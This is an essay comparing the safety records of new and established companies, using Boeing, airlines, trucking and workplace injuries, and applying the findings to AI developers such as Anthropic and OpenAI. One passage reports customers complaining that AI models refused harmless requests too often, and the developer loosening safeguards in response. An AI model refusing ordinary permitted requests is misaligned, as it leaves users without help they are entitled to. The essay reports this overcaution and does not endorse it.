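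The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the changes as minor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 perceived possible undue pressure.

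Boeing had experienced engineers, written procedures, and a regulator that had certified its aircraft for decades, all of which a new company lacks. Its failure shows that old companies can also have serious safety lapses, but not that they are as likely to have them as young companies are.

The Boeing case also does not prove that competition was enough to cause the lapse. Airbus was in the same race and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo. Many critics trace Boeing's decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, managers paid more attention to costs and the share price. By common estimates, the crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion in direct losses, far more than a second sensor and extra training would have cost. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model knowingly accept their risk, whereas Boeing's managers seem to have misjudged theirs, perhaps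 because they had so much to gain from believing that the plane had hardly changed.

### How founders leave a mark

Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay on the liability of newness is also the source of an opposing idea, which researchers now call imprinting. He noticed that organizations often keep features from their founding long after the original reasons for them have gone. Early employees choose later ones, often people like themselves, and build their routines around the first decisions, so changing any of those decisions means changing much else.

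The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is one of the best-known studies of founders' influence. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) began with 100 high-technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, all in their first decade. They examined how founders had thought about why employees would stay, whom the firm would hire, and what would keep work on course. Five combinations of answers were especially common.

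| Founder's model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What keeps work on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | People with exceptional promise | Professional standards and independence |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Colleagues and shared culture |
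| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Formal rules |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the right skills | Close supervision |

*Building the Iron Cage*, a 1999 paper by the same researchers, found that years later, firms whose founders had favored bureaucracy employed more managers and administrators than firms whose founders had favored commitment. The project followed firms only while they were young, so it can't establish whether a founder's model survives for 25 years.

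*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that changing the founder's model caused more employees to leave, which then hurt the firm's performance. The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, and the paper attributes this mainly to disenchantment among the "old guard". *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* (Hsu, Baron and colleagues) reports that firms that changed the founder's model were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it.

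Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing a firm's model would do more damage than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider, because the model was closer to the firm's identity. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), a new chief executive slowed the growth of a firm's share price for a time but did not significantly raise its risk of failure. The outcome depended on whether the original model survived the change of leader.

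If caution works like an employment model, a company founded on it would have good reason to keep it, even under a new chief executive. By the same logic, a company founded on speed would find it hard to become careful. The evidence is indirect, because these studies measured employment practices and business success, not accidents. Some firms may also have changed their model because they were already failing, in which case some of the trouble attributed to the change came before it.

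Founders with a strong sense of mission might be drawn to the commitment model, which relies more on shared culture than on the standard routines that safety work needs. So a company could keep its founders' concern for safety for many years and still lack the procedures to act on it.

### The argument for safety as a founding purpose

Anthropic's founders make the fullest case that safety can be built in from the start. Before he founded the company, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, where he helped discover "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve with more data and computing power. Time's *Inside Anthropic* describes his concern that such progress, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety. In an account quoted by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, he recalls a group of colleagues who believed that "you needed something in addition to just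 scaling the models up". He left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him.

Anthropic's founders wrote their purpose into the company's legal form. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors.

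They also argue that caution is good for business. Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela, is quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first had reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* likewise credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. In a magazine profile reposted on Readwise, Amodei accepts that "you can’t really fight the market head-on", but he hopes to start a "race to the top" in which other developers copy whatever makes Anthropic successful.

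This amounts to saying that the race model overstates how much safety sets a team back. Suppose customers value safety enough to offset half of the speed a team loses to it. In the version where nobody knows any team's skill, each team would then choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. If customers valued safety enough to offset all of the lost speed, teams would have no reason to cut it.

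Customers probably pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent figures or leak its clients' data. But it gets no direct benefit from a safeguard that stops someone else from making a biological weapon, and it may be annoyed if that safeguard blocks a harmless request. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers worried about how often the models refused requests. Relaxing the safeguards wasn't necessarily careless, since some of those refusals may have protected nobody, but customers were pushing for fewer restrictions.

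Anthropic has also given up business for its principles. It refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's prospectus lists as a risk that other customers may delay or decide against purchases because of the dispute. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's purpose influences its decisions, but its consequences count against the claim that principles always attract customers. The company's rapid growth doesn't prove that claim either, since many buyers may have chosen its models just for their coding ability.

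The claim about staff is more plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. A company that abandons its safety mission risks losing them, much as the Stanford firms lost their long-serving employees. But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic makes Anthropic more cautious and may make OpenAI less so. The industry as a whole becomes safer only if such moves attract new people to safety work or lead companies to change to keep their staff.

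Anthropic's prospectus contains a more direct example of safety coming before speed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company delayed training a new model for over a month, a long time in this industry, while it strengthened its protection against theft. However, a stolen model would hurt Anthropic as well as the public, so even a company that cared only about profit might have accepted some delay.

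### Why competition may be harder on young companies

Competition may put more pressure on younger companies. Alphabet and Meta can rely on advertising revenue if an AI model is late, while Anthropic has little to sell apart from its models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 45% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 13% a month. If a one-month delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, the company's revenue would be about 12% lower. For a company that earned a tenth of its revenue from AI, with that tenth growing at the same rate, the same delay would lower total revenue by a little over 1%.

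Anthropic could survive such a loss, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly to meet those commitments, which makes every delay more worrying.

Older companies can feel threatened too. The A320neo threatened one of Boeing's most important products, so revenue from other aircraft did little to reassure the company. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022 because they feared ChatGPT would threaten the company's search business. Other income makes it easier for a company to wait only if the competitor's product doesn't threaten that income too. If young companies cut safety more than older ones in the same race, their dependence on a single product could explain the difference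 even if they were no less experienced.

### Two companies with similar missions

OpenAI began with a safety mission too. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to try to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI first. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, and Amodei's group left the following year.

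Both companies started with safety missions, so any later difference between them must be at least partly due to something else, such as how each raised money, who stayed, or who could overrule the chief executive. Defenders of the founding-purpose view could reply that a mission statement is only a small part of what founders pass on. The Stanford researchers studied whom firms hired and how they managed employees, and two companies with similar missions can differ greatly in both. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that outsiders can learn little from a founder's stated purpose until they know how the company makes decisions.

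The two companies have also behaved alike. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in which both warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*), a reason OpenAI could equally have given. The race model would predict similar behavior from competitors under similar pressure.

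### How to tell the explanations apart

If competition is the main cause, a company's safety practice should change with competitive pressure, even over periods too short for its age to matter. The company would shorten its safety tests after a competitor's release and lengthen them when it had a comfortable lead. Companies in similar competitive positions would get similar safety grades, whatever their age. A law requiring the same tests of every company would improve safety at old and young companies alike, while experience alone would do little.

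If founding purpose matters most, companies of the same age facing the same competition should differ in their safety practice, and the differences should last. A careful company would stay careful under a new chief executive, and a company that abandoned its original approach would lose many of its longest-serving employees. The youth argument predicts that careless young companies will catch up as they develop routines, whereas imprinting predicts that many never will.

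The most useful evidence would come from moments when several developers face the same pressure at once. Suppose a competitor releases a much better model and every other company has to decide whether to finish its safety tests before responding. If they all cut their tests short, competition is the most likely explanation. If only the young ones do, the cause may be inexperience or dependence on a single product, and researchers could separate these two by looking at young companies with other sources of income. If some young companies finish their tests while others of the same age and wealth do not, their founders may explain the difference.

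## Whether new companies have more accidents

New trucking companies have about twice as many crashes per vehicle as established companies of similar size. New airlines seem to have had more fatal accidents than older ones, but crashes are too rare to show how many more. In workplaces generally, new firms often report no more injuries than old ones, but they may leave many injuries unreported.

### New airlines after 1978

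Until 1978 the US government controlled which airlines could fly between states and what they charged. Deregulation let in dozens of new airlines, and many people feared that inexperienced companies would be dangerous. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85 on maintenance spending, government inspections, near collisions and accidents. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that Kanafani and Keeler could not show that the new airlines were less safe. The new airlines may have spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near collisions, though the statistical evidence for this was weak.

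Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) counted deaths instead and got a much more alarming result. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) gives their figures for 1979–86. A passenger's chance of dying on any one flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new airlines, nearly 14 times higher. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each from a single accident. The new airlines carried so few people that these three crashes were enough to give the whole group a high death rate.

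The choice of measure explains much of this disagreement. American investigators define an accident broadly enough to include both a crash that kills everyone on board and a mishap that breaks one person's bone. Most of the studies Rose reviewed found no excess of accidents at new airlines when they counted all of these together. One, by Evans (1989), covered 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987 and found that new ones had fewer than half as many accidents per flight as established ones, other things equal. Evans thought regulators might have been watching the new airlines more closely. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found no significant difference on five of six measures, but new airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, against 0.22 for established ones. They also had almost four times the rate of accidents caused by pilot error.

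Rose's own research on 35 airlines found a similar split. More experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, but experience had no reliable effect on accidents overall. Perhaps experience matters most in emergencies, when a crew's response can determine whether people die, but the numbers are too small to be confident of that.

Researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Continental and Braniff as new because both had restarted after bankruptcy, but adjusted for this statistically. Southwest was classed as new and Pacific Southwest as established, though both had flown within a single state before 1978. Studies of fatal accidents counted World Airways as new, though it had run charter flights for years before it began scheduled interstate service. Its two accidents in very few flights gave it a rate of 51 per million departures in 1981–85, compared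 with 12.5 for the next-highest airline in Rose's sample.

The answer also depends on the period studied. Savage compared airlines in 1991–95 and found that new ones had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 5.05 for established ones. An incident is an event, such as an engine failure, that threatens safety without causing serious injury or major damage. New airlines also had more near collisions, but they had fewer "pilot deviations", in which a pilot breaks a flight rule (1.48 per 100,000 departures, against 2.46). Savage called this a quick analysis, and it did not adjust for differences in routes or aircraft. Savage calculated that even if new airlines were 50% more dangerous, they would have caused only 1.3 extra deaths a year, because they made so few flights.

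### Trouble in the second and third years

*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programs for Congress, compares 79 airlines in their first five years with 203 older ones. The older group includes 20 airlines that moved into it from the newer group between 1990 and 1994. New airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, and established ones had 0.36.

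Much of that gap comes from the type of aircraft the airlines flew. Small commuter aircraft had more accidents than larger ones, and new airlines made most of their flights in commuter aircraft. New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones, 0.48 compared with 0.46. Among airlines with larger aircraft, the rate was 1.35 for new airlines and 0.30 for established ones, but the new airlines' rate is based on only four accidents at three airlines. If new airlines had matched established ones in each class of aircraft, they would have had nine or ten accidents instead of 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

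Incidents are more informative than accidents because there were many more of them. New airlines had 176 incidents, but would have had about 123 at established airlines' rates for each class of aircraft. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although a minority of airlines produced most of it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) summarizes the Transportation Department's reply, which pointed out that 41 of the 79 new airlines had no accidents or incidents. Only 21 had more than one incident.

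The figures for each year of operation are more revealing than the averages.

| Year of operation | Departures | Accidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures | Enforcement actions per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 223,661 | 1 | 5.37 | 16.10 |
| Second | 444,170 | 2 | 9.46 | 26.12 |
| Third | 536,483 | 4 | 10.81 | 16.22 |
| Fourth | 392,231 | 4 | 8.41 | 11.98 |
| Fifth | 565,094 | 2 | 5.49 | 6.02 |
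| Established airlines | 50,483,336 | 180 | 5.35 | 7.25 |

New airlines started with about the same incident rate as established ones, but their rate doubled by the third year before falling back. If inexperience alone were the problem, the first year should have been the worst. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, had not noticed this pattern until GAO showed it to them. They suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. GAO also mentioned shaky finances and heavy use of outside contractors as possible causes.

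The table fits the FAA's theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that an airline's standards slip once it has passed the inspections required before its first flight. The recovery is also less certain than it looks, because it appears only among commuter airlines. New airlines with larger aircraft still had high incident rates in their fourth and fifth years, though they made only about 41,000 flights in those years.

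The enforcement figures need more caution because they are subject to detection bias. Among airlines with larger aircraft, the FAA took action against new ones about eight times as often per flight as against established ones, but it also inspected them about three times as often. If inspectors find violations in proportion to how often they look, new airlines would still have about 2.6 times as many violations after adjusting for the extra inspections. This adjustment is rough, since inspectors may have visited some airlines more often because they had already found problems there.

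### ValuJet

ValuJet is the best-known example of a new airline that grew too fast. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. In October 1994 inspectors found 35 violations, including a plane that had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The FAA fined the airline $8,500 for the two most serious. A second detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. According to GAO, ValuJet's incident rate through the end of 1994 was 40% above the average for new airlines with larger aircraft, but the FAA inspected it only about a third as often.

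After four more incidents in early 1996, the FAA began a special review, and ValuJet's president, Lewis Jordan, agreed to slow the airline's growth. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out on a ValuJet flight from Miami, and the plane crashed, killing all 110 people on board. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* describes an FAA report, written nine days before the crash, that put ValuJet's accident rate at 3.06 per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.43 for 14 other low-cost airlines.

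Accident investigators blamed three organizations. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had handed over unused oxygen generators for shipment without packing or labeling them properly. ValuJet had failed to supervise SabreTech. The FAA had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, and it had not responded adequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators.

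ValuJet was adding planes every few weeks and may well have had too few people to supervise its contractors, so the theory about growth fits this part of the story. But the rules for cargo holds had nothing to do with ValuJet's youth, and an older airline carrying the same cargo could have had the same fire. ValuJet's record was also far worse than that of other low-cost airlines, and the gap was much wider than the one between new and established airlines as groups. ValuJet ignored many warnings, but so did Boeing, an old company, with the 737 MAX.

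### New trucking companies

Trucks crash often enough for researchers to make much more reliable comparisons. A trucking company that wants to carry goods between American states must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which then monitors it for 18 months. An auditor checks that the company has basic safety controls within its first 12 months, while long-distance bus companies are checked within 120 days. A company can fail automatically for breaking any one of 16 rules. FMCSA's *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) counted about 34,000 new interstate companies a year from 2011 to 2015. The share that passed their audits rose from 68% to 82% over that period.

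These checks come after the trucks are on the road. In 2012, Congress ordered a written exam for new companies, but the regulator missed its 2014 deadline and still had no exam ten years later.

The strongest evidence that new trucking companies are more dangerous is an FMCSA analysis updated in December 2023 and presented at a research forum in April 2024 (Stowe, *New Entrant Training and Testing*). It compared 174,247 companies that completed the 18-month program between 2015 and 2020 with 696,988 randomly selected established companies of similar size, four for each new one. In the two years after finishing the program, the new companies had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, against 4.26 for the established ones. Their rate of fatal crashes was also nearly twice as high, at 0.26 against 0.14.

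Matching companies by size makes this result more convincing, because it reduces the chance that new companies look dangerous only because they are small. These companies had also survived 18 months of monitoring, so the analysis left out many that failed early. However, Stowe counted crashes per vehicle, and a new company that drives each truck farther will have more crashes even if its drivers are just as careful. New companies may also take more dangerous routes or hire younger drivers.

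Older studies partly account for distance by counting crashes per mile. In 1988 Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found that companies with about three years' experience or less had more crashes and broke more rules than older ones, a pattern they called a "safety learning curve". The Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), a government study, tested the idea on 23,575 company reviews. It found that violations of safety rules fell steadily with company age, but crashes per mile did not. Companies more than eight years old had the fewest crashes per mile, but the youngest did not have the most.

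The Volpe Center suspected that it had misjudged some companies' ages. It had counted age from when a company's registration entered a federal database, but a survey showed that some companies had operated for a long time before registering. Counting old companies as new would make the two groups look more alike. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Safety "Learning Curve" for New Carriers* (2000) describes a later government study that did find a link between age and crashes per mile. Nearly half of new companies had crash rates in the worst band, compared with fewer than a quarter of experienced ones. Because the study measured crashes per mile, extra driving is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

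A small group of very unsafe companies may account for much of the higher crash rate among new companies. In 2015, according to FMCSA, new companies had 3.31 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 2.10 for other companies. The rate was 7.12 for new companies that had repeatedly failed roadside inspections, with at least half of their inspected drivers or vehicles ordered off the road. FMCSA concluded that these companies were largely responsible for the difference. As with airlines, new companies were riskier on average, but many were safe.

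Some evidence suggests that lack of knowledge causes part of the problem. In a trial in Montana in 2005–06, trainers spent half a day with each of 221 new companies, explaining the safety rules. Over three and a half years, these companies had about 0.06 crashes per driver, compared with 0.112 at untrained new companies. A second trial, in 2010–12, found a reduction of about 27%. If the trained companies had volunteered, they may have been more careful to begin with. The second trial's analysis also covered only 170 of its 243 companies, and those left out included the 39 that had not completed a practice audit.

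Another common statistic, the share of crashes that involve new companies, is less useful because it depends on how many new companies there are. FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse* reports that new companies' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022. The headline refers to new drivers, but the figures are about new companies, whose drivers may have decades of experience. FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* notes that monthly registrations of new companies doubled from 8,500 in 2019 to 17,000 in 2021. The share of crashes could therefore have risen without any new company becoming more dangerous.

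### Injuries that nobody reports

Studies of workplace injuries cover far more industries, but they depend on employers and workers to report them. In *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*, Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser (2014) examined injury claims from 2001 to 2005 at Pennsylvania firms with a single workplace, looking at injuries serious enough to cost someone a day's work. New firms had no more of these injuries than old ones, and perhaps slightly fewer.

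The result changed when Seabury and colleagues looked only at firms that had reported at least one injury in 2000. Among these firms, injury rates in later years fell with the firm's age. They thought underreporting could explain both results. A firm that has reported one injury evidently knows how to report and is willing to, so its later figures are more trustworthy. But the selection could also have made new firms look worse if they were smaller, because a small firm that had an injury in 2000 may have been unusually dangerous.

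Other records also suggest that small employers underreport injuries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) gives a 2023 rate of 1.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at workplaces with up to 10 employees, and 3.1 at those with 50 to 249. Yet *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) found that the smallest workplaces had the highest death rates. Underreporting could explain both findings, because an employer can leave a broken wrist out of the records much more easily than a death. This is a simpler explanation than small workplaces having fewer but deadlier accidents. Most new firms are small, so underreporting would make them look safer than they are.

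Detection bias makes new companies look less safe in some industries and safer in others. The FAA inspected new airlines with larger aircraft more often, which helped it find their violations. In trucking, Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the system for choosing companies to review needed 30 months of data, so enforcement concentrated on established companies. At ordinary workplaces, the new firms that know least about safety rules may also know least about reporting. A low number of reported failures is weak evidence about a company's safety unless someone has checked how thoroughly the company looks for failures.

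Seabury and colleagues cite a study of firms in Ontario from 1998 to 2002 (Tompa and Fang, 2008), which found that reported injury rates were 13% higher in a firm's first two years. If new firms in Ontario also underreported injuries, the true difference was larger.

A more recent survey avoided relying on injury reports by asking new owners what they were doing about safety. The Safety Mag's *New small businesses often lack basic safety management, IWH study finds* (2026) describes the results, which Lynda Robson of Canada's Institute for Work & Health presented in April 2026. Robson's team surveyed 851 Ontario businesses that had registered one to three years earlier, excluding low-risk industries such as finance, and asked about nine basic steps, including looking up the legal requirements and identifying hazards.

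About a quarter of the businesses had taken none of these steps, and only 10% had taken all nine. Almost two-thirds had taken fewer than two, and 41% of that group had hazards serious enough to worry the researchers. Owners who knew more about safety and felt more confident about managing it were more likely to have started. This fits the idea that new companies neglect safety because their owners haven't learned how to manage it. But the survey had no comparison group of older businesses, and half of the businesses surveyed had only two to five employees, so the results might reflect small size rather than newness.

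### Companies that disappear from the data

Survivorship bias can make even accurate records misleading, since old companies may look safer only because careless ones have closed. ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, mentions a Canadian study in which businesses that lasted at least five years had less than half the injury rate of those that lasted two years or less, but the survivors may have been safer from the start.

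The airline studies have a related problem. By the time Savage made his comparison, Air Florida and People Express had disappeared, and Southwest, which Kanafani and Keeler had counted as new, was in the established group. Savage was therefore comparing the new airlines of the 1990s with some of the most successful new airlines of the previous generation. In fiscal year 2014, FMCSA found violations in 76% of inspections in truck companies' first month and 66% in their eighteenth. This fall is also hard to interpret, because some companies probably learned the rules, but some of the worst may have left the business.

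*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020) examined more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were significantly less likely to survive. The researchers judged safety by claims for injuries that kept people off work, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected safer firms to last longer. They concluded that preventing injuries often cost a firm more than it saved, except where injuries were extremely common.

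If this pattern holds elsewhere, survivorship has the opposite effect. Careful companies are more likely to disappear, so the old companies that remain look worse, and any improvement with experience is larger than it appears. But the Oregon result doesn't prove that neglecting safety helped firms survive, because a firm with plenty of orders may have both more injuries and a better chance of survival.

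Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking companies as they age. *Occupation Injuries and Employer Dynamics* (Nestoriak, 2014) did this for American workplaces from 2003 to 2012. As in Pennsylvania, new workplaces reported lower injury rates than continuing ones, but the workplaces that stayed open had fewer injuries relative to their size as they got older. This is better evidence of learning than a comparison of old and new companies in a single year. The low rates at new workplaces remain puzzling, though underreporting is again a possible explanation.

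### How much of this applies to AI developers

Frontier AI resembles trucking in that many of the people at risk are outsiders. FreightWaves notes that most of the 5,472 people who died in large-truck crashes in 2023 were in other vehicles. Trucking companies and AI developers can therefore save money on safety by putting strangers at risk. But the companies themselves are very different. Owners with a single truck accounted for most of the recent surge in registrations, while Anthropic has thousands of employees and more than $100 billion. Half a day's training may help a trucker who doesn't know the rules, but it would do little for an AI developer that already employs specialists and faces problems nobody has solved.

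Aviation is a better comparison for the most serious risks because disasters are rare and follow many smaller failures that investigators can learn from. ValuJet's incidents and violations gave plenty of warning before its crash. AI developers' security incidents may be similarly useful, but researchers have no measure of exposure as simple as the number of flights, and they depend heavily on what each developer discloses.

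New airlines also needed certification before they could operate. GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996) reports that about half of applicants never completed the process, mainly because they lacked money. Studies of new airlines therefore covered only companies that were certified, and these flew aircraft that other companies had designed and regulators had approved. AI developers need no such certificate to start training models, and they design the technology as well as operate it. New companies may pose more risk in AI than they did in aviation.

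On the other hand, older AI developers have less of an advantage than established airlines and trucking companies, which had been doing the same job for decades. Google had no such head start in testing for dangerous capabilities, and each new generation of models makes some of what it has learned obsolete. The difference between Google and its younger rivals could therefore be much smaller than the twofold difference in truck crashes.

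The timing of new airlines' problems may be more relevant. Their incident rates peaked in the third year and were close to normal by the fifth. Anthropic is now five years old and OpenAI is almost eleven, so both should be past the most dangerous period if the risk depends on a company's age. But if the FAA was right that rapid growth caused the airlines' problems, a developer whose revenue has just risen more than thirteenfold could still be in that period.

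## Whether pressure to grow makes companies less safe

Workers suffer more injuries at companies that barely meet a profit forecast, and small and midsize airlines have had more accidents after poor financial years. The effect of growth itself is harder to study, but the history of driverless cars suggests that expanding too quickly is also dangerous.

Growth, targets and shortage of money often occur together, but each problem has its own remedy. A start-up may, for example, use up its cash on hiring to reach a growth target. A company whose fleet has grown faster than its training, as ValuJet's probably had, needs to expand more slowly. If managers are straining to reach a target, they need a lower target or a stronger reason to care about injuries. If the company is short of money, new capital may help, and inspectors should watch the company closely until it gets the money.

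### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Analysts forecast a listed company's profits each quarter, and its share price may fall sharply if it misses the forecast. eBay's share price fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, investigated whether managers who try to avoid such a fall neglect safety. They linked injury records from individual American workplaces in 2002–11 to the profits of the companies that owned them.

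UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of more than 35,000 yearly workplace records at 868 companies. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, compared with 3.69 at other companies. After adjustment for other differences between companies, the gap was between 5% and 15%. Caskey and Ozel, who did the study, put it at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

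The extra injuries at companies that narrowly met or beat the forecast seem to come from what managers did to reach it. Companies that beat the forecast comfortably had fewer injuries, so being busy and successful doesn't explain the result. Companies that missed it also had fewer injuries, so lack of money doesn't explain it either. Managers who missed by a cent or two presumably wanted to reach the target just as badly, so the desire to reach it isn't enough to explain the difference.

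Caskey and Ozel found signs that companies met forecasts in two ways. Some got more work out of each employee. A 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries at companies that just met the forecast than at other companies. Others cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and injuries rose as this spending fell. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so discretionary spending is only a rough measure of cuts to safety.

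The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injury rates was weaker where someone tracked injuries and managers would notice the consequences. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for injury insurance. The link was also weaker at companies that depended on government contracts, since agencies may refuse to hire a firm with a poor safety record.

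Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, measuring each one's profits against a goal based on its recent performance. The university reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its goal. For every 10% that profits differed from the goal, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doubted that managers consciously traded safety for profit. He argued that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it.

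Private companies have no analysts' forecasts to meet, but a start-up must still meet the growth rate it promised at its last funding round. Anthropic, now a listed company, has forecasts to meet as well. This need not make it less safe, because analysts also watch what companies do. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. But UCLA Anderson Review mentions a 2020 study in which injuries at public companies fell in the two years after private-equity firms bought them. The new owners had no quarterly forecasts to meet, but they also wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

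### Airlines short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Using earlier profits mattered because a crash is expensive and can itself reduce an airline's profits. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

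The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link is explained by bad managers who both lost money and neglected safety. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with about 2.8% fewer accidents at small airlines and 1.8% fewer at midsize ones. At large airlines the figure was 0.7%, which could easily be chance.

Accidents were too rare to prove that small and large airlines differed, but the difference was clear for incidents. An extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at midsize ones. Large airlines reported slightly more incidents after profitable years. Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money when profits fell, or that regulators might give them less freedom to cut back on safety.

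Experience also mattered. An airline that had flown 2.5 billion more miles reported 63% fewer incidents, other things equal. A new airline usually lacks both money and experience, so anyone who simply compares new and old airlines will attribute to youth some of the harm that thin profits cause.

Maintenance spending was a poor guide to airline safety. An earlier paper, *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987), found that airlines with low maintenance spending per mile usually had half to two-thirds the accident rate of airlines with high spending. International airlines may explain this, since they spent heavily on maintenance and also had more accidents. Ranking AI developers by the share of computing power they devote to safety could be misleading for the same reason, because a company with more dangerous models needs to devote more.

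Rose's results seem to conflict with Madsen's. If shortage of money causes accidents, airlines far below their goals should be the most dangerous, but Madsen found them safer than airlines close to their goals. This may be partly because Rose looked for a steady rise or fall, while Madsen looked for a peak. Rose also measured profits in absolute terms, so a chronically poor airline having a normal year would count as unprofitable in Rose's study and as close to its goal in Madsen's. Even so, inspectors following Rose's findings would focus on small airlines with falling profits, while Madsen suggested concentrating on airlines close to their goals.

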